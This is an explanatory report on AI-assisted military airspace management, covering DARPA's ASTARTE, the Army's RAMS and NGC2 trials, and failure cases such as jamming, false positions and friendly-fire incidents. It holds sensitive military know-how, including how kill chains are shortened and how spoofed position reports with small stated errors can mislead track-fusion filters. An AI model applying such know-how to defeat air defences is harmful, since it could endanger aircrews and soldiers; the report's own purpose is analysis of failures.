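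Researchers can prove some properties of small neural networks, for example that a policy never turns towards an aircraft within a certain distance. Each proof covers one trained network and a stated range of inputs. Engineers have to repeat it after retraining, whereas a geometric test changes only when somebody edits it.

One way round the difficulty is to check the learned policy's output with an engineered test. This suits Osipychev and colleagues' system, which produces a complete route that can be tested with ordinary geometry before the aircraft follows it. Even if nobody can fully explain how the policy found the route, it is simple to calculate whether the route passes within 200 metres of a known track. Patrikar and colleagues add a similar safety layer beneath their learned planner. The layer alters a plan as little as possible to prevent a collision, but it assumes that other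 aircraft fly in straight lines, so it can miss a conflict when one of them turns.

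## Which militaries are adopting it, and what have their tests shown?

Since 2020 the American armed forces have tried two new airspace management systems, DARPA's ASTARTE and the Army's RAMS, in simulations and exercises. Developers and users report that the software saved a lot of time in these trials, but they have published very few measurements. The Army still runs its airspace on the older TAIS, which General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Tactical Airspace Integration System (TAIS)* describes as the Army's system of record, in use in every theatre.

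### ASTARTE, from 2020 to 2025

An American predecessor to ASTARTE ran from June 2004 to July 2008 and published its final report, *Joint Airspace Management and Deconfliction (JASMAD)*, in 2009. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Systems & Technology Research to develop algorithms and sensors*, past attempts at a live joint picture of the airspace were too complex and burdensome because they tried to force every service's operations and data into one framework.

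DARPA announced ASTARTE in April 2020 as an "engine" that would work with the command systems each service already had, so the services would not have to buy a new common system. In DARPA's *Real-time Airspace Awareness and De-confliction for Future Battles* (2020), the programme manager, Paul Zablocky, said that coordinating artillery with other airspace users by voice often gave an enemy time to fire and move away.

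DARPA chose a hard case, the airspace above an Army division within reach of enemy missiles and air defences. Military & Aerospace Electronics gives its size as about 360 square miles and 18,000 feet high, or roughly 30 km by 30 km by 5.5 km. DARPA wanted software that would predict conflicts there and propose solutions, with a risk level for each. It also wanted cheap sensors to track aircraft, weapons in flight and hazards such as balloons, and a virtual laboratory for testing everything.

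Two companies won contracts for the first phase. Raytheon received $7.58 million to develop its Airspace Tactical Automation System, according to Shephard Media's *Raytheon aids DARPA effort to improve battlefield airspace management*. Systems & Technology Research, a Massachusetts company, received $8.3 million for the virtual laboratory and its own planning algorithms and sensor network.

An early test, held from 1 to 12 August 2022, checked data links between Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and Fort Leavenworth in Kansas. Staff at Nellis sent simulated tracks of friendly aircraft to Fort Leavenworth, and the test succeeded when two Army systems there, one of them TAIS, received them all. The U.S. Air Force's account, *Joint Battle Labs assess DARPA program, reduce joint-fires execution time* (2022), claims a time saving in its title but reports no timed fire missions.

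The simulated battle at Fort Leavenworth in late 2022 tested route planning. An Army planning suite called IMPACT (Integrated Mission Planning and Airspace Control Tools) sent ASTARTE a request with a start point, an end point, a time and a range of heights. ASTARTE returned a complete flight path through or around the reserved volumes, treating each as an obstacle only while it was active. For example, a zone active until 10:20 blocks a helicopter due there at 10:15 but not one due at 10:25, so the planner can lengthen the route or delay the take-off.

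Zablocky told DARPA that the software could produce complex alternative routes "in seconds". DARPA did not say how long staff took to plan the same routes by hand, so it is unclear how much time the software saves. The demonstration took place entirely in simulation, and DARPA planned to begin live testing the following summer.

In 2023 the Air Force moved the trials to Nellis. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AF Battle Lab supports cross-service airspace/fires management field experiment*, ASTARTE received live aircraft positions from Red Flag, a large air combat exercise. It received them over Link 16, a data network that military aircraft use to report their positions. Staff at Nellis added simulated artillery and enemy forces. Soldiers acting as a JAGIC and airmen acting as an Air Force control centre then shared the airspace over ranges in Nevada, California and Utah.

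When ASTARTE found a conflict, it showed the operators the cause and a list of remedies ranked by the commander's priorities. The airmen ran it alongside their usual control software to compare the two. The Air Force reported that the operators assigned and deconflicted fires "faster" but published no times. It also listed improvements it wanted, including a closer link with its own control software for very dense airspace and data on each aircraft's fuel and weapons.

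In a later trial at Nellis, which the U.S. Air Force reported at the end of August 2023, a simulated JAGIC ran through its standard drills. Raytheon had changed the display and the training to show operators how the software produced its options. Mary Schurgot, who had taken over the programme at DARPA, said that the operators relied on the older systems much less than in previous tests and understood the software better. Her account is evidence that people were willing to use ASTARTE, but it doesn't show that the recommendations were right, because operators can also rely on software that makes mistakes.

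The aircraft at Red Flag were unusually easy to track because they reported their own positions over Link 16. Most small drones don't carry Link 16, and enemy drones don't report their positions at all. DARPA had planned its low-cost sensors partly to track such drones, but the published accounts of the trials describe only the software.

The Army next took the software to Project Convergence, its series of large experiments with the other services and allied forces. At the Capstone 4 event in 2024, soldiers from two corps tried IMPACT, the suite that ASTARTE had connected to at Fort Leavenworth. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Army successfully demonstrates IMPACT Mission Planning System* (2024) describes the main purpose as collecting soldiers' feedback on mission planning in flight companies. Raytheon demonstrated ASTARTE at the same event.

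Raytheon then expanded the scenarios the software could handle and took it to Capstone 5 at Fort Irwin, California, in 2025. Army and Air Force staff directed artillery, jets and attack helicopters against moving or newly found targets, using a mix of real units, simulators and computer-generated forces. Each operator saw only the information their job required. In its announcement, Raytheon said that ASTARTE saved time and improved decisions compared with manual methods, but it gave no figures for either (ASDNews, *Raytheon Demos Critical Software System to Improve Decision Making in Airspace Deconfliction*, 2025).

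That announcement, in May 2025, is the last clear public record of ASTARTE. The staff at Nellis had helped prepare a strategy for transferring it to the Army and Air Force, but neither service appears to have announced fielding it. The Army began developing RAMS at Capstone 5 as well. Ballew credits RAMS to "several commercial partners" without naming them and doesn't mention ASTARTE, so it is unclear whether any of Raytheon's work went into RAMS.

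### The Army's request of July 2025

In late July 2025 the U.S. Army asked companies for software to manage airspace with AI. Breaking Defense's *Army seeks AI/ML tools to tame crowded airspace under NGC2 push* reports that the Army wanted both a "fight tonight" tool built from existing technology and a longer-term "vision" of a system that could grow and adapt. The list of functions included finding and resolving airspace conflicts in real time, incorporating drones and loitering munitions, predicting how users would occupy the air, and coping with jamming. The Army was also interested in predicting the movements of enemy drones.

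Companies had until 29 August to reply to the Army's request. DefenseScoop's *Army wants AI tech to help manage airspace operations* reports that the Army wanted a "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough functions to be useful, ready for the 25th Infantry Division by November. The division would use it at a Joint Pacific Multinational Readiness Center exercise in Hawaii, which began on 7 November, ten weeks after the deadline. That is enough time to adapt an existing program, but it leaves little time to train a model on the division's own traffic, test it and teach soldiers to use it. The request carried no contract, though the Army might fund products that did well at the exercise.

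It is uncertain whether any company delivered. Officers of the division reviewed the exercise in slides for the Army's drone summit the following February (25th Infantry Division, *Air Summit panel*, 2026). Soldiers had flown 375 drones for a total of more than 550 hours, about an hour and a half per drone. The slides mention no AI-enabled airspace product, but a company may have brought a prototype that the officers left out of a short presentation.

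If so, the prototype had not solved the division's main airspace problems. TAIS could not exchange data with Maven, a data and mapping program that headquarters staff use, or with TAK, the map application that soldiers carry on phones and tablets. The officers attributed this to a gap in policy on passing data between networks. TAIS was also not fully connected to the helicopters' planning software, and coordinating measures reached the battalions late. The officers wanted automatic translation between the three programs and position reports directly from the drones, neither of which a trained model would have provided.

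The slides also include two questions that the officers could not yet answer: whether brigades can manage airspace effectively, and which level of command should do it. The officers did learn that free use of drones usually mattered more to the division than helicopter flights. Software that ranks options would need to give weight to that preference.

The 25th Infantry Division later tested Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's shared-data programme, in exercises called Lightning Surge. The third took place in May 2026 during Balikatan, an exercise in the Philippines. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), soldiers in Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines linked sensors, artillery and airspace management through one data platform. The division had lacked this kind of connection in November. The Army did not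 report how long an airspace clearance took using the platform.

Lockheed Martin leads the companies working with the division. Its *Surging Ahead with Speed to Meet Next Generation Command and Control* (2026), reporting on the fourth exercise, says that AI and shared data can cut the "kill chain", the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, from minutes to seconds. The company gives no separate figure for airspace clearance, so it is unclear how much faster that part became. Commanders kept the final decision throughout. Brig. Gen. Shane Taylor, who manages the NGC2 network programme, said in the U.S. Army's *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders' readiness across the Pacific* that AI would "continue to be a decision aid".

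### The Ivy Sting exercises

The Army chose the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado as its main experimental unit for NGC2. In July 2025 it gave the first prototype contract to a team led by the defence technology company Anduril that included Palantir and Microsoft. The division then tested the system every month or two at Fort Carson, in exercises called Ivy Sting. In the first exercise, in September, soldiers fired live artillery missions through NGC2 for the first time (Heininger, 2025, *'It's about lethal formations'*).

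The first public figure for time saved came from Ivy Sting 3 in December. Maj. Walt Ange, who runs the division's JAGIC, told The Washington Times (2025), "We've gone from minutes to, right now, seconds." Before a strike, staff had to make sure that the airspace was clear and that the soldiers on the ground and the weapon were ready. This could take up to 20 minutes with the older methods.

The same exercise showed that the software was unfinished. The division wanted a group of towed guns to move about and fire on orders sent from its headquarters, but a new program for artillery calculations could not handle some of the missions. Its developers had first written it for rockets, and had added guns and other ammunition over the summer and autumn. It still took detailed weather data from a system more than 15 years old, and soldiers struggled to bring that data into NGC2 securely. One soldier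 called the result an "admin shoot", meaning it met a formal requirement but was not realistic combat training.

Ellis, the division's commander, said that this part of the software was not due until January. The division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives for the exercise. That is a good score for a prototype, but The Washington Times doesn't list the objectives, so we can't tell how many concerned airspace. The failure with the guns also limits what Ange's figure can show, because airspace software needs a shell's path before it can look for conflicts, and the artillery program could not yet produce the calculations for some missions.

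The division widened the tests in May 2026 with its Ivy Mass exercise, which spread NGC2 across Fort Carson and a second training area. Opponents in the exercise attacked the system with hacking and jamming. In June the Army chose one set of data software for both divisions, with Anduril in charge and Palantir and Raft supplying parts of it. A reserved volume of airspace entered in one application should then appear in the others without anyone copying it.

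Project Convergence Capstone 6 followed in July at Fort Irwin, where the division fought a live opposing force in the desert. The Army declared the ten-month prototyping effort over and said that NGC2 was ready to expand to other units, beginning with the headquarters of I Corps later in 2026. Ellis was more measured in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), saying that "NGC2 is functional but not optimized." He expected the division to spend another year refining how it fights with the system.

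### How much time does RAMS save?

At Capstone 6 the division used RAMS, a group of applications on NGC2 that shows aircraft positions, reserved volumes, flight corridors and fire missions on one screen. According to Ballew, deconfliction took a well-trained cell more than 45 minutes with the older methods and under five with RAMS. That would be the largest time saving with figures in the public American record.

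The figure is difficult to reconcile with the one from Ivy Sting 3, although both come from the same division.

| Event | Time with the older method | Time with the new software | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Leavenworth, late 2022 | Not given | Seconds | Producing alternative flight routes |
| Ivy Sting 3, December 2025 | Up to 20 minutes | Seconds | Readiness of airspace, ground troops and weapon |
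| Lightning Surge 4, 2026 | "Minutes" | Seconds | The whole kill chain |
| Capstone 6, July 2026 | More than 45 minutes | Under 5 minutes | Deconfliction in the JAGIC, with no stated start or end |

The December and July figures almost certainly describe different tasks. The December check covered more than airspace, so it should have taken longer than deconfliction alone, but its old time was less than half as long. The new time also rose from seconds in December to as much as five minutes in July, although the division had spent seven more months improving the software. Ange may have meant a single shot, while the July figure may cover a larger plan with several flights and fire missions. Or one figure may measure only the computer's calculation, while the other includes the time people took to read and approve the result.

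Col. Jason Raub, whose directorate oversees the development of RAMS, also spoke in the same article of combining planning and airspace data "in minutes instead of hours".

How useful the software appears depends heavily on the baseline delay it is compared with. If enemy mortar crews stay in one place for 15 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment, the probability that a crew is still there after t minutes is e^(−t/15). That is 72 per cent after five minutes, 26 per cent after 20 and 5 per cent after 45. Cutting the delay to five minutes would therefore make the artillery about 14 times as likely to find the crew in place if the baseline were 45 minutes, but less than three times as likely if it were 20.

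The origin of the 45 minutes is also unclear. Ellis said in December that he would not take the division's older systems to Capstone 6. If he kept to that plan, nobody could have timed both the old systems and RAMS there, and the 45-minute figure came from an earlier exercise or from experience. Ballew does not report how many clearances the division timed, whether five minutes was typical or the best result, or whether traffic was equally heavy in both cases. He also gives no count of errors, and a four-minute clearance would improve the average time even if RAMS had missed a helicopter.

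A large saving is nevertheless plausible. In a hypothetical 45-minute clearance, staff might spend five minutes comparing flight paths and 40 making calls, waiting for answers and retyping coordinates. An algorithm that compared the paths instantly would still leave the other 40 minutes. If shared data cut those 40 minutes by nine-tenths, the clearance would take nine minutes, even with people still comparing the paths by hand.

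Ballew's explanation fits this pattern. He attributes the saving to planning and viewing flight corridors and fires on one screen, and he mentions physics-based analysis but no trained model. The Army's 2025 request emphasised machine learning, but its best-known result a year later is mainly evidence of the benefits of combining the data and automating the geometry. RAMS might contain learned components that he didn't mention, but his figures would not show how much they contributed.

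The measured time may also exclude much of the drone traffic that prompted the work. RAMS already has tools for planning drone missions, but Ballew writes of the "planned inclusion" of drones across the division, and of "launched effects", the small drones that soldiers release from aircraft or vehicles, once the data network has matured. Helicopters and artillery are fewer and easier to track, so a time measured without most of the small drones is weak evidence of how long the work would take with many of them. Software could still do the extra comparisons quickly, but obtaining a current position for every drone would be harder.

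The two obvious outside evaluators are the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who assesses whether equipment works in realistic conditions, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Ballew and the Army's announcement at the end of Capstone 6 cite no assessment by either. The saving is therefore still the Army's own claim, and the Army developed RAMS and wants to replace its older software with it.

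RAMS is best described as a prototype on its way into service. Ballew calls it ready to move into the operational force, but the Army's plan for I Corps covers NGC2 as a whole and gives no date for RAMS. More than 60 companies contribute to NGC2, and the Army intends to keep adding and dropping suppliers, so the version soldiers receive may differ from the one tested in July. The new units will provide a useful comparison, because the 4th Infantry Division spent months helping to shape the software, and staff using it for the first time will probably be slower.

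### Europe, NATO and Ukraine

The American armed forces publish a lot about their exercises, so their longer record doesn't prove that they are ahead. The accounts of ASTARTE and NGC2 don't cover Israel, Australia or China, or European efforts to adapt civil drone-traffic systems for military use, so they can't be used to rank militaries.

American units in Europe have relied on simpler tools. At Hohenfels, the JMRC trainers run a desk that receives the exercising unit's airspace plan, draws it in Maven and shares the map through a chat application. The desk also approves flights by the larger drones and passes on news by radio. Because the map is flat, the trainers use colours to show height. They consider three-dimensional models more effective, but prefer a program that everyone can open to the official airspace system. The green, amber and red scheme that Laga describes is simpler still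 and needs no software to find conflicts.

NATO's best-documented project is a data network for its eastern flank. The Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV reports that the alliance is building the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative to watch the borders with Russia and Belarus, from northern Finland to the Black Sea. The concept includes thousands of drones, sensors and satellites. Its central part is a "data backbone" that would connect several allies' incompatible command systems and send sensor reports to headquarters in real time. It is still in development, and its product manager is Maj. Ben Schiff of the US Army.

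The network is meant to find and strike an attacker. Știrile ProTV does not describe any function for keeping friendly aircraft, drones and shells apart. The backbone could still help with that task, since airspace software first needs shared tracks. Allies whose systems cannot exchange data face the same difficulty as the 25th Infantry Division, on a larger scale.

The plan would also make airspace control harder. Schiff wants software to fly the dull parts of a mission, such as circling in search of a target, while people decide what the drone strikes. He wants this because pilots are in short supply. "We can't pilot a million drones at the same time," he said, in translation. If software is flying a drone, an airspace cell has no crew to call when it wants the drone moved. The cell needs a way to send the new route to the software, and the software must be able to reject a route the drone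 cannot fly.

Ukraine uses AI in the air more widely than NATO does, but mainly inside individual weapons. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the state-backed innovation platform Brave1, said more than 200 Ukrainian companies were developing AI components for drones, missiles, radars and other systems, with uses including decision support, navigation, and guidance in the last part of a flight. Some drones can fly themselves for short periods, but ground operators do most of the piloting in both the Ukrainian and Russian forces.

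Wild Hornets, a Ukrainian company that makes an interceptor drone called Sting, expects AI to be used in almost every stage of a flight, starting with finding and identifying targets. A company spokesman said people would still make the final choice of target. Accurate tracks are especially important for interceptors because they hunt enemy drones in airspace that friendly drones also use. Hrytseniuk and Wild Hornets describe how AI helps a drone navigate and hit a target, but not how commanders keep hundreds of friendly drones from colliding or flying into their own side's artillery fire.

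## What goes wrong when data are missing, false or jammed?

A conflict test compares tracks, so it can't be more accurate than the tracks. The formula for closest approach gives the correct distance between two displayed positions even if one of the aircraft is somewhere else. If an aircraft has no track, the software never tests it, and the screen looks the same as it would if the aircraft weren't there.

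| Failure | What the software shows | What an operator could notice | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone reports no position | Only its reserved zone, or nothing | An active zone with no drone in it | Treat the whole zone as occupied until the unit confirms a landing |
| A report arrives late | The aircraft where it used to be | An old time stamp, or a symbol that jumps | Widen the margin as the report ages |
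| The identity is wrong | A normal track with the wrong label | A speed, height or origin that doesn't fit the label | Hold fire and check by a second method |
| The position is false | A normal track in the wrong place | Disagreement with radar, or an impossible jump | Ignore the suspect source and return to set zones and heights |
| A link fails | Frozen tracks, or tracks moving on predictions alone | Many tracks that stop updating together | Follow the lost-link plan and procedural control |
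| Two headquarters have different pictures | A consistent picture on each screen | Different answers to the same question by radio | Obey the stricter picture until staff reconcile them |
| Enemy drones follow no plan | An unidentified track, or nothing | Sightings by troops or pilots | Keep crewed aircraft out of airspace that no sensor covers |

### Aircraft without a track

A friendly drone with a broken transmitter still has an entry in the airspace order. Staff can keep other aircraft out of its zone, which wastes airspace but is safe as long as the drone stays inside. An enemy drone has no entry, so the software can find it only through sensors.

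On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded, according to an Army report obtained by The Associated Press and relayed in Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The account does not mention AI, but airspace software that relied on the same radar would not have shown the drone either.

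Software can reduce this danger by showing which areas its sensors cover. A valley behind a ridge would then appear as unobserved, and an officer could weigh the risk before sending a helicopter through it.

### Late reports and wider margins

If an aircraft flying at 60 metres per second last reported its position 20 seconds ago, it may be up to 1.2 kilometres from where the display shows it. The software can move the aircraft's symbol forward along its last course, which removes the error if the aircraft flew straight. But if the pilot turned back just after the report, the aircraft could be nearly 2.4 kilometres from the symbol.

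The safe response is to widen the margin by the distance the aircraft could have flown since their last reports. Suppose two aircraft must stay at least 200 metres apart and both reports are 20 seconds old. If each aircraft could have flown 1.2 kilometres towards the other in that time, their displayed positions must be at least 2.6 kilometres apart.

Wider spacing uses up airspace quickly. On a regular grid, a layer ten kilometres square has room for 2,500 aircraft at a spacing of 200 metres, but only about 15 at 2.6 kilometres. If the reports were five seconds old, the spacing would be 800 metres and the layer would hold about 156. Real traffic is never so orderly, but the comparison suggests a faster data link could free more airspace than a better route-planning algorithm.

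Artillery also has to wait longer. A helicopter crossing a line of fire at 60 metres per second blocks it for about seven seconds if the margin is 200 metres on either side, and for 47 seconds if the margin is 1.4 kilometres.

### The Washington collision

The controllers at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport faced the same trade-off between margins and traffic. On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an airliner collided near the airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, sets out the board's analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

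The standard separation there was 1.5 miles laterally or 500 feet vertically. Applying it all the time would probably have meant holding helicopters often, and perhaps making airliners abandon landings. Controllers instead let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by eye. The NTSB concluded that relying on this method created an unacceptable risk.

The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, but the NTSB found that this did not contribute to the accident because radar was still tracking it. The controller's conflict alert also worked, activating about 26 seconds before the collision. It applies three algorithms to the aircraft's present and predicted positions.

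The failures were in communication and height. Radio interference removed the word "circling" from the controller's first warning, so the helicopter crew missed a clue that the airliner would turn towards a different runway. The instructor pilot said he had the airliner in sight, but he was probably looking at the lights of another aircraft. After the alert, the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that".

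The instructor's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, which was within the combined errors that the design allowed. But a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, over the river's eastern shore, had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from an airliner on the normal approach, so the permitted error was larger than the gap. Airspace software that treats reported heights as exact could also allow gaps smaller than the altimeter error.

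The NTSB began its statement of probable cause, quoted in AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026), with the decision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach.

The NTSB's analysis describes no AI in the accident. Its simulations suggest that a different conventional system could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the actual alert. The crew would still have had to find the helicopter and react. The simulations don't show whether AI would have prevented the collision.

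More alerts might not have helped the controller. The conflict alert was audible during 18 of his transmissions in the half hour before the accident. Homendy cites research estimating that 81 to 87 per cent of such alerts are nuisances. A wider margin would produce more nuisance alerts.

### False positions and failed links

Jamming drowns out a signal, while deception replaces it with a false one. Jamming is usually easier to notice because reports stop arriving, often from many aircraft at once. A receiver using a false signal keeps reporting a position, and may give a small margin of error even though the position is wrong.

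A false position report with a small stated error can mislead the Kalman filter, which gives more weight to reports with smaller stated errors. Suppose a false satellite position has a stated standard deviation of 12 metres, and a radar measurement has one of 60 metres. The filter gives the false report 25 times as much weight. If that report is a kilometre out and the radar is correct, the combined estimate is about 960 metres out.

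Software can compare the two reports before it combines them. The expected difference between them has a standard deviation of about 61 metres, so a gap of a kilometre should trigger a warning, but a gap of 100 metres might not. The comparison also cannot show which report is false, so the operator needs a third source, such as a crew that can see a landmark.

Officers who briefed the Army's drone summit on the war in Ukraine expected ordinary satellite navigation to fail there. Hamilton quotes Lt. Col. Mary-Kate Shuster as telling the summit, "We'll need to have Soldiers that can read maps." Some drones in Ukraine are connected to their operators by a fibre-optic cable, which resists jamming but doesn't provide the drone's position.

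When a data link fails, tracking software may keep moving each track along its predicted path. This is useful for a few seconds, but after a minute most of the positions are guesses, even though the screen may still look orderly. A safer display would mark these tracks clearly and remove them after a set time, leaving only the reserved zones. Controllers would then switch to procedural control.

### USS Gettysburg

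Several of these failures occurred together over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, local time, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 Super Hornet. The jet was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, and the cruiser's crew mistook it for an anti-ship missile. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired a missile at another Super Hornet and narrowly missed.

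Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions, was out for about three hours on the evening USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18. It came back more than two hours before the shooting, but it had been unreliable for weeks. The ship also had trouble with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft and waits for its transponder to reply. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the display sometimes showed old IFF data or failed to match a reply to the right track. The sailors on duty did not know that the system had failed.

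Other sources that might have exposed the mistake were also weak. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead also had problems. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser's observers believed all friendly aircraft had landed and labelled the two Super Hornets "unknown".

The legal adviser on the staff of the carrier strike group, which included both ships, saw friendly symbols on what the cruiser had declared a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the staff's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

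Poor preparation made these faults more dangerous. The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the strike group. It was responsible for the group's air defence but had missed the planning for that night's attack. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises the lack of joint training and the crew's failure to challenge mistakes forcefully.

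None of these accounts describes AI being used in the decision to fire. The ship's Aegis combat system is automated and had software faults, but the commanding officer made the decision. The Navy investigation found that decision wrong given all the information available to him. A better program might have detected that the IFF data were old, but it would have depended on the same faulty equipment. The evidence doesn't show that AI would have prevented the shooting.

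### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E jets during the 2026 war with Iran, as CENTCOM, the command in charge of American operations in the Middle East, confirmed in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The jets were shot down on the morning of 2 March, Kuwaiti time, while Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

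The cause is less certain. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* says it was unclear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. In an unverified claim on state television, Iranian pilots later said their own aircraft had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*).

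An IFF failure, a missed radio call or a pilot's mistake would each need a different remedy. None of these accounts mentions AI, but because the cause hasn't been established, they don't rule out that AI contributed or support a claim that it would have saved the jets.

An American F-16 crashed into the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CENTCOM was investigating whether friendly fire had brought it down, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026), which relays The New York Times. The crash is therefore not yet a confirmed friendly-fire loss.

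### El Paso

The closure of airspace over El Paso, Texas, shows how two authorities can fail to coordinate even in peacetime. On the night of 10 February 2026, the FAA announced a ten-day closure, then reopened the airspace within hours. The decision stemmed from the Pentagon's plans to test a laser against drones flown by Mexican drug cartels, according to *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure* (Lee and Boak, 2026).

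Officials told reporters that the FAA feared the laser could endanger aircraft. The two agencies had planned to discuss it on 20 February, but the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval, according to DW's sources. The Trump administration gave a different explanation, saying that cartel drones had entered American airspace.

Reports disagree even about the target. A US official told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), that Customs and Border Protection had used the laser to shoot down a suspected cartel drone. One source in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) said the object was a balloon. A later report said the laser had hit nothing.

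That report, OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), describes a second incident about 50 miles away later that month. This time, the military used a laser to bring down the border agency's own drone. The FAA closed a smaller area, which did not affect commercial flights.

Most of the El Paso story comes from unnamed officials, so it is weaker evidence than the Navy and NTSB investigations. The accounts don't mention AI. A shared display might have shown the FAA where the laser would fire, but it could not have settled whether the Army needed the FAA's approval. In the second incident, a current list of friendly drones might have helped if the laser crew had received and checked it.

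### Why exercise data may mislead a model

A model trained on exercises may learn patterns that disappear in war. Suppose an exercise has 90 friendly drones and ten enemy ones. The enemy drones never answer an identification signal, and 2 per cent of the friendly ones fail to answer. About 85 per cent of silent drones are then enemies, so a model trained on the exercise would treat silence as strong evidence of an enemy.

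In war, jamming might silence 36 of the friendly drones, or 40 per cent. With ten enemy drones still in the air, only 22 per cent of the silent drones would be enemies. If the model keeps using the old pattern, it will label many friendly drones as hostile. These numbers are invented, but in a real case the Gettysburg's crew labelled friendly jets "unknown" when the identification equipment had failed.

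Exercises include some jamming and heavy traffic. Defense News reports that nearly 1,000 people tested drones and counter-drone defences in a round of Project Flytrap in Lithuania, sometimes with tens of drones at a time. The Army expects a single brigade to use hundreds of drones. Soldiers also behave differently when a mistake can't kill them, and an enemy can change tactics after seeing how a system responds.

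The small amount of real flight data is another limit. The 25th Infantry Division flew its drones for about 550 hours in the Hawaii exercise, or 23 days nonstop, whereas the policy that Osipychev and colleagues trained needed about three years of simulated flight. Developers will therefore rely on simulators for most of the training. They can delete, delay and falsify reports in the simulators and measure how often the software wrongly declares the air clear, but this will cover only the kinds of failure they thought of.

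Engineered rules can also fail in new conditions. A rule that drops any track after ten seconds without a report would delete the tracks of many friendly aircraft during jamming. But an engineer can find and change that limit, which is much harder to do in a trained model.

### What must run locally

If the software runs in a distant data centre, a cut link can stop the calculations as well as the flow of data. According to GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, the most capable AI models will probably need computing power outside the drone, over links that an enemy can jam. Smaller models can run on board but do less. GovAI estimates that it will be at least one to three years before most drones can carry models as capable as today's best.

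Most airspace calculations need little computing power. If checking one pair of airspace users takes about 30 arithmetic operations, checking all 19,900 pairs among 200 users takes roughly 600,000, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The learned policy described by Osipychev and colleagues has about 68,000 adjustable values, which fit in less than 300 kilobytes. A headquarters would need a remote connection mainly to use a large language model, for example to summarise messages, so it should be able to clear a shot without that connection.

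The headquarters also needs local copies of the latest airspace order, the map and every drone's lost-link plan. Its computers should be able to merge reports from nearby radars and radios, test for conflicts and show the age of each report. Even then, it would lose sight of aircraft that only distant sensors can track.

Two disconnected headquarters could also assign the same airspace to different users. To prevent this, commanders can give each headquarters its own zones before the link between them fails and require both to keep the boundaries fixed until it returns. They can also set an expiry time on clearances, so that permission to fire lapses if the headquarters can't renew it. When the link returns, staff need to compare the two headquarters' records before either one uses the other's airspace again.

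## How do operators train the system, and what must they learn themselves?

At the Ivy Sting 2 exercise in November 2025, Joseph Welch, the executive in charge of NGC2, told reporters that he did not expect soldiers to do much manual training of AI models. According to the U.S. Army transcript, he described soldiers' responses to recommendations as "a form of reinforcement training". He was answering a question about software that recognises targets in drone video, but airspace software could learn the same way. An officer who accepts one new route and refuses another leaves a record of both choices, which a developer could use to train a model.

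### Other ways to teach a model

Operators can also label examples by attaching the right answer to each one. Ellis's soldiers did this when they taught a model to recognise wrecked vehicles on their range as tanks. He told reporters that the division had tried the model against only one target, whose position it roughly knew, and that he could not say how much time the model saved. In airspace control, soldiers could label radar tracks as drones, birds or helicopters, or past clearances as safe or unsafe.

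Soldiers who fly and fight in a simulator expose the software to behaviour that engineers would struggle to script, such as a pilot turning back early because the weather looks bad. They also show developers what to fix. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through exercises that began with basic simulations and ended with units firing live rounds.

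The software can learn more from a corrected proposal than from a rejected one. If it suggests moving a drone north and the officer moves it two kilometres east instead, the record contains both the rejected answer and a better one. But a correction takes time to enter, while a click to accept or reject takes no extra work, so clicks are the easiest training data to collect.

### Does any airspace tool learn from its operators?

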